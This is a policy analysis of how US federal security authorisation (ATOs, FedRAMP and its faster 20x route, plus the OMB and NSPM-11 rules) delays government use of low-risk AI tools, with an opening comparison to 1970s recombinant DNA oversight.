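NIH could enforce its rules by withdrawing research money. According to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, an institution that receives federal money for any recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including privately funded projects. In 1980 it emerged that an American scientist had carried out a gene-transfer experiment in Italy and Israel to avoid the committee's oversight, and NIH barred him from funding. Large AI developers don't depend on research grants, so a government would need another way to enforce its rules.

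Commercial pressure was also much weaker in 1975, when the technique had no practical application. Many of the leading scientists could meet in one conference centre and agree on what to do. The few companies that develop frontier models could meet as easily, but each would risk losing customers by delaying a release. Once biotechnology had products to sell, its companies made the same argument about foreign competition that AI companies make now. In the mid-1980s Richard Mahoney of the chemical company Monsanto warned that regulatory delays might leave American farmers buying engineered seeds from Japan or Europe.

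The 1976 rules were mainly meant to prevent accidents, while reviewers of AI models also have to consider deliberate misuse. K-12 also stayed much the same from year to year, so evidence of its safety remained relevant. A new frontier model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked, so one model's good safety record is only limited evidence about the next. An exemption like the one for K-12 would make more sense for models no more capable than ones already in wide use without serious harm, and reviewers would have to test for new abilities before applying it.

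## US government software authorisation: delay for low-risk AI tools

US federal employees often can't use AI tools at work that the public already uses. A senior official in their agency must first sign an authority to operate (ATO), which accepts the security risk of using the software for government work. If the tool runs on a provider's servers, as most AI tools do, the agency must also use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). These reviews protect police files and health records, but until 2025 they could take two to three years even for a tool that only summarised published documents.

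### How an authorisation works

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that one thorough check of a cloud service would be enough for every agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, runs it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the procedure in *Cloud Security* (2024).

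The provider first classifies its service by how much harm a security failure would do. The AI tools in the table are illustrations.

| Impact level | Harm from a security failure | Example of an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Summarising published reports |
| Moderate | Serious | Drafting internal emails and contracts |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Searching police or medical records |

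Higher levels require more security controls, such as encrypting stored data or recording who logs in. Providers take these from a catalogue published by the standards institute NIST. The moderate level requires more than 325, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Procurement Sciences Achieves FedRAMP Moderate Authorization*, a report on an AI tool for writing bids for government contracts.

An accredited outside assessor then tests the service. The provider usually also needs a sponsor, an agency willing to review the evidence and issue the first ATO. FedRAMP's staff check the results and add the service to a public list. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each must still review it and issue its own ATO, as the technology think tank ITIF explains in *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020).

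### A low-risk tool on the old route

The table shows the costs and times that a small company would have faced in 2024 when seeking authorisation for an AI tool that summarises published reports and court rulings. Federal staff would give the tool only public documents. The costs are GAO's estimates for 2020 to 2022, and the times come from an account that FedRAMP (2025) published at the end of September 2025.

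| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sponsor | No limit | Not recorded |
| Write the security plan and pass the assessor's tests | Not recorded | $300,000 to $3.7 million for the provider |
| Sponsor's review and ATO | Not recorded | $12,000 to $706,000 for the agency |
| FedRAMP's final review | Over a year, sometimes nearly two | Not recorded |
| Whole process, once the company has a sponsor | Two to three years | |
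| Approval of each significant change afterwards | 4 to 12 months | Not recorded |

FedRAMP's new managers had an interest in making the old system look bad. But the figure for significant changes comes from a software industry group that complained about it in 2023, long before those managers took over.

The cost estimates are rough because each organisation counted different things. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million included its staff, contractors and changes to its systems. The Small Business Administration estimated its own cost at $18,000 per service it sponsored, while the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) estimated its cost at $380,000. A GAO official told Federal News Network that this uncertainty about costs would probably deter providers.

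The summariser would probably have cost less to authorise than most services, because FedRAMP had lighter controls for low-risk software that stores no personal data. But low-impact services made up only 7% of the authorisations that GAO counted at large agencies in April 2023. This may be because most government work involves some sensitive data, or because providers preferred to qualify once for the level most agencies wanted.

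Even a modest cost could keep a small company out of the federal market. A company that spent $500,000 on authorisation and made a profit of $25,000 a year from each agency would need ten agencies for two years to recover the money.

### Where the delay came from

An agency that sponsors a service pays for a review that benefits every other agency. Suppose the summariser would save each of 20 agencies $50,000 a year and cost $100,000 to sponsor. The government as a whole would gain $900,000 in the first year, but the sponsor would lose $50,000. An industry group told the government in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

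A joint board of three departments offered a route to authorisation that didn't require a sponsor, but in 2020 it typically reviewed only three providers a quarter. The board later stopped work for nearly a year. By late 2024 nearly 90 services were waiting for FedRAMP's approval, and its office planned to complete 50 in the coming year. At that rate, the office would have needed almost two years to clear the queue, even if no new services had applied.

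Agencies can also lose much of the benefit of a shared review by repeating it. Suppose a full review takes 1,000 hours and a quick check of the finished evidence takes 100. If one agency does the full review and nine others do only the quick check, the total is 1,900 hours, but it rises to 5,500 if each of the nine repeats half the review instead.

The old rules suited software that changes slowly. Assessors tested a service once a year, and providers needed approval before making a significant change. A new frontier model comes out about every four months, so a wait of 4 to 12 months for each change would have left federal staff one to three versions behind the public. Many providers also built a separate government version of their product, which FedRAMP says was usually worse and more expensive than the commercial one.

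As in other reviews, the official who signs the authorisation may have to answer for a breach but rarely for a delay. FedRAMP says its final reviews used to aim to eliminate all risk, a standard that no useful software can meet, even if the documents it handles are harmless.

Providers caused some of the delay. Agencies told GAO that some providers did not understand the process and submitted incomplete documents. Providers complained that assessors were inconsistent and that they had to change their systems to meet federal requirements. Both agencies and providers had trouble getting timely answers from others involved.

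### Clearing the backlog

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Reviewers stopped trying to remove every risk and focused on giving agencies the information they needed to decide. They completed 131 authorisations on the old route, more than the 50 planned, and cut the final review to under 30 days. In its first 13 years, FedRAMP had authorised just over 350 services, or about 27 a year.

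The office did this after its budget had fallen, so a lack of money cannot fully explain the earlier delays. But staff had to drop almost all their other work, which they could not do every year.

Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports GSA's estimate that an authorisation took about five weeks, down from over a year. The five weeks appear to cover only FedRAMP's own review, so the comparison is misleading for a new provider, which must first find a sponsor and go through the assessor's tests and the sponsor's review.

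Nextgov also links the improvement to FedRAMP 20x, a faster procedure that GSA launched in March 2025. But 20x produced only 13 of that year's 144 authorisations. Most of the improvement came from less exhaustive reviews of services on the old route.

### FedRAMP 20x and the priority for AI

FedRAMP 20x changes the evidence a provider has to submit as well as the speed of the review.

| | Old route in 2024 | FedRAMP 20x |
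|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Usually required | Not required |
| Evidence | Hundreds or thousands of pages about specific controls | Measurements of key security indicators, many of them automated |
| Later checks | Mainly yearly | Near-continuous reports |
| Significant changes | Approval beforehand | Notice to agencies |

For example, an automated check could verify daily that all of the summariser's administrators log in with a second form of identification. The company could also switch to a newer model without waiting for permission, much as a medical device maker can under an approved change plan. FedRAMP also allows the notification process on the old route.

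FedRAMP (2025) reported that the first pilot, for low-impact services, attracted 26 providers, more than the joint board had processed in its last four years. According to FedRAMP (2026), a pilot for the moderate level began on 18 November 2025 and produced its first approvals 108 days later, on 6 March 2026.

In August 2025, GSA (2025) gave AI services priority for authorisation, and FedTech (2026) reports a two-month goal for some of them. Perplexity's search tool, which answers questions from the web and links to its sources, is similar to the summariser and took this priority route. Nazzaro (2025), in *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*, reported its place on the route on 19 November. According to FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, it received a low-level certification on 1 February 2026. The interval was about 74 days, slightly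 over the goal but far less than the two to three years on the old route.

On 2 November 2026, FedRAMP announced that Perplexity had become the first company with full certification at the moderate level, now called Class C. Perplexity had joined the priority route almost a year earlier. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that agencies were already using the product under a limited pilot certification. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini also had pilot certifications, according to Will (2026) in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

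The wider programme is behind schedule. FedRAMP expected to open 20x to all low- and moderate-level providers by the end of March 2026 but did so only in August. It planned a high-level pilot for the summer, but its changelog shows it was still consulting on the requirements in October. A government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 interrupted the work, and the office had nearly ten unfilled full-time posts. On 22 November 2026, the FedRAMP marketplace listed 557 certified services, and 37 of them (7%) had come through 20x. Nearly 100 companies had entered the new pipeline.

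These companies may not move as fast as those in the pilots. The first three providers in the moderate pilot had already completed the low pilot, and each spent five to six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before submitting, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). Giving 100 companies the same help would take at least 500 hours.

Agencies also have to act. In May 2026 most had not reviewed any evidence from 20x, and Perplexity's public listing showed one authorisation and no reuse by other agencies. Perplexity charges only $0.25 per agency until March 2027, so an agency will spend far more on reviewing the tool than on buying it. The VA has removed one obstacle by clarifying that a provider can win a contract before it has FedRAMP certification (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

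### When a security review is worth the wait

Even a tool that only summarises public documents carries some risk. Staff may paste in confidential text, or an intruder may use the provider's software to reach the agency's systems. But the likely damage is much smaller than with a tool that handles medical records.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that either tool would save 1,000 employees an hour each per week, that each hour is worth $50, and that a review reduces the chance of a serious breach from 1% to 0.5%.

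| | Public documents | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from a breach | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Expected damage averted | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Cost of a five-week delay | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Cost of a two-year delay | $5.2 million | $5.2 million |

A five-week review is clearly worth its cost for a tool that handles medical records. For one that handles public documents, it costs five times as much as it saves, and a two-year review costs about 100 times as much as it saves. The figures for public documents hold only if the tool receives nothing else, which an agency could ensure by connecting it only to published material and preventing staff from uploading files.

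Long reviews did not guarantee basic security. In 2025 FedRAMP tried to warn providers, all of which had passed its review, about an emergency directive from the cybersecurity agency CISA. FedRAMP (2026) acknowledges that the messages systematically failed to reach them because of badly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP now requires providers to deal with its messages promptly and tests whether they do.

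Some agencies have also done too little to secure software after approving it. In June 2026, GAO found that the State Department, the VA and the Small Business Administration had not fully implemented continuous monitoring and incident response for cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). For low-risk tools, agencies could probably prevent more harm by moving some effort from the first review to monitoring.

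A faster review may still miss more. Assessors in the moderate pilot were unsure how deeply to test. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes submissions that ranged from extremely high quality to "terribly confusing". The final rules of June 2026 require more assurance than the pilots did, but 26 companies received pilot certifications before FedRAMP finished the framework. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, says that security and speed can coexist. He may be right, because automated checks can reveal a fault months before a yearly test would.

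A year without serious breaches among the 37 services certified through 20x would be only weak evidence that it was as safe as the old route. If 1% of services had a serious breach each year, there would be a 69% chance that none of the 37 had one in its first year. If the faster route doubled the rate to 2%, the chance would still be 47%.

### Using tools without approval

Some agencies have used cloud services without FedRAMP's approval. In a 2019 audit, GAO found that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use the programme. One used 90 unauthorised services, and the other 14 used 157 between them. Nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, still reported using unauthorised services in late 2022.

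Slow approval may have contributed, but GAO's audits do not show that it did. Officials at the VA and the Treasury said that some services met their agencies' specific needs and that others were older than FedRAMP. GAO also blamed OMB for not checking that agencies followed the rules.

AI makes it easier for individual employees to avoid the review, because a free chatbot needs no purchase or installation. Someone without an approved summariser can paste a document into a public one on their phone, and the agency may never know. GAO's counts of agency services would not include this use.

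A long review could be counterproductive if staff use unapproved chatbots while they wait. Suppose a free chatbot is ten times as likely to leak a document as a tool that has passed a quick check. If more than 10% of the staff who want a summariser use the chatbot during the review, the agency will have more leaks than if it had allowed the checked tool from the start. A quick approval limited to public documents would make staff less tempted to use the chatbot, though they would still need clear rules about confidential documents.

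### The rule for high-impact AI

A separate OMB rule, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, requires extra safeguards only for "high-impact" AI. Broadly, this is AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The rule was still in force in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) cited it as guidance for AI outside national security systems.

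This rule sensibly requires extra safeguards for a tool that helps decide who receives a disability benefit, but generally not for a summariser of published reports. However, the rule does not replace the ATO or FedRAMP, so an agency could quickly establish that the summariser is not high-impact and then wait much longer for its security authorisation.

### NSPM-11 and the newest models

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409, tells military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". It gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly bring in new models from several companies. The stated aim is to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls this a tacit admission that classification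 and procurement rules had left staff behind the public.

The NSA's director and other officials had the same 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Agencies could therefore start buying faster before they had agreed on those tests. Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum treats speed and safety as work that can proceed in parallel, although they have often conflicted. Early access under Executive Order 14409 could help by giving testers a model before its release. But the tests under that order measure how well a model can attack computers, while an authorisation must also establish whether the model will keep an agency's data safe.

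Critics fear that the memorandum sacrifices too much for speed. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush exposes Americans to danger, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Their concern is strongest for surveillance and weapons, whereas summarising published reports faster poses little threat to anyone's rights.

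NSPM-11 could slow updates by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that staff depend on for their missions without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects agencies from changes that make a system fail during an operation. But unless agencies define "material modification" narrowly, even small updates may have to wait for approval, as they might under the American AI Security Act. FedRAMP has been dropping advance approval of individual changes because that requirement left civilian agencies with outdated software.
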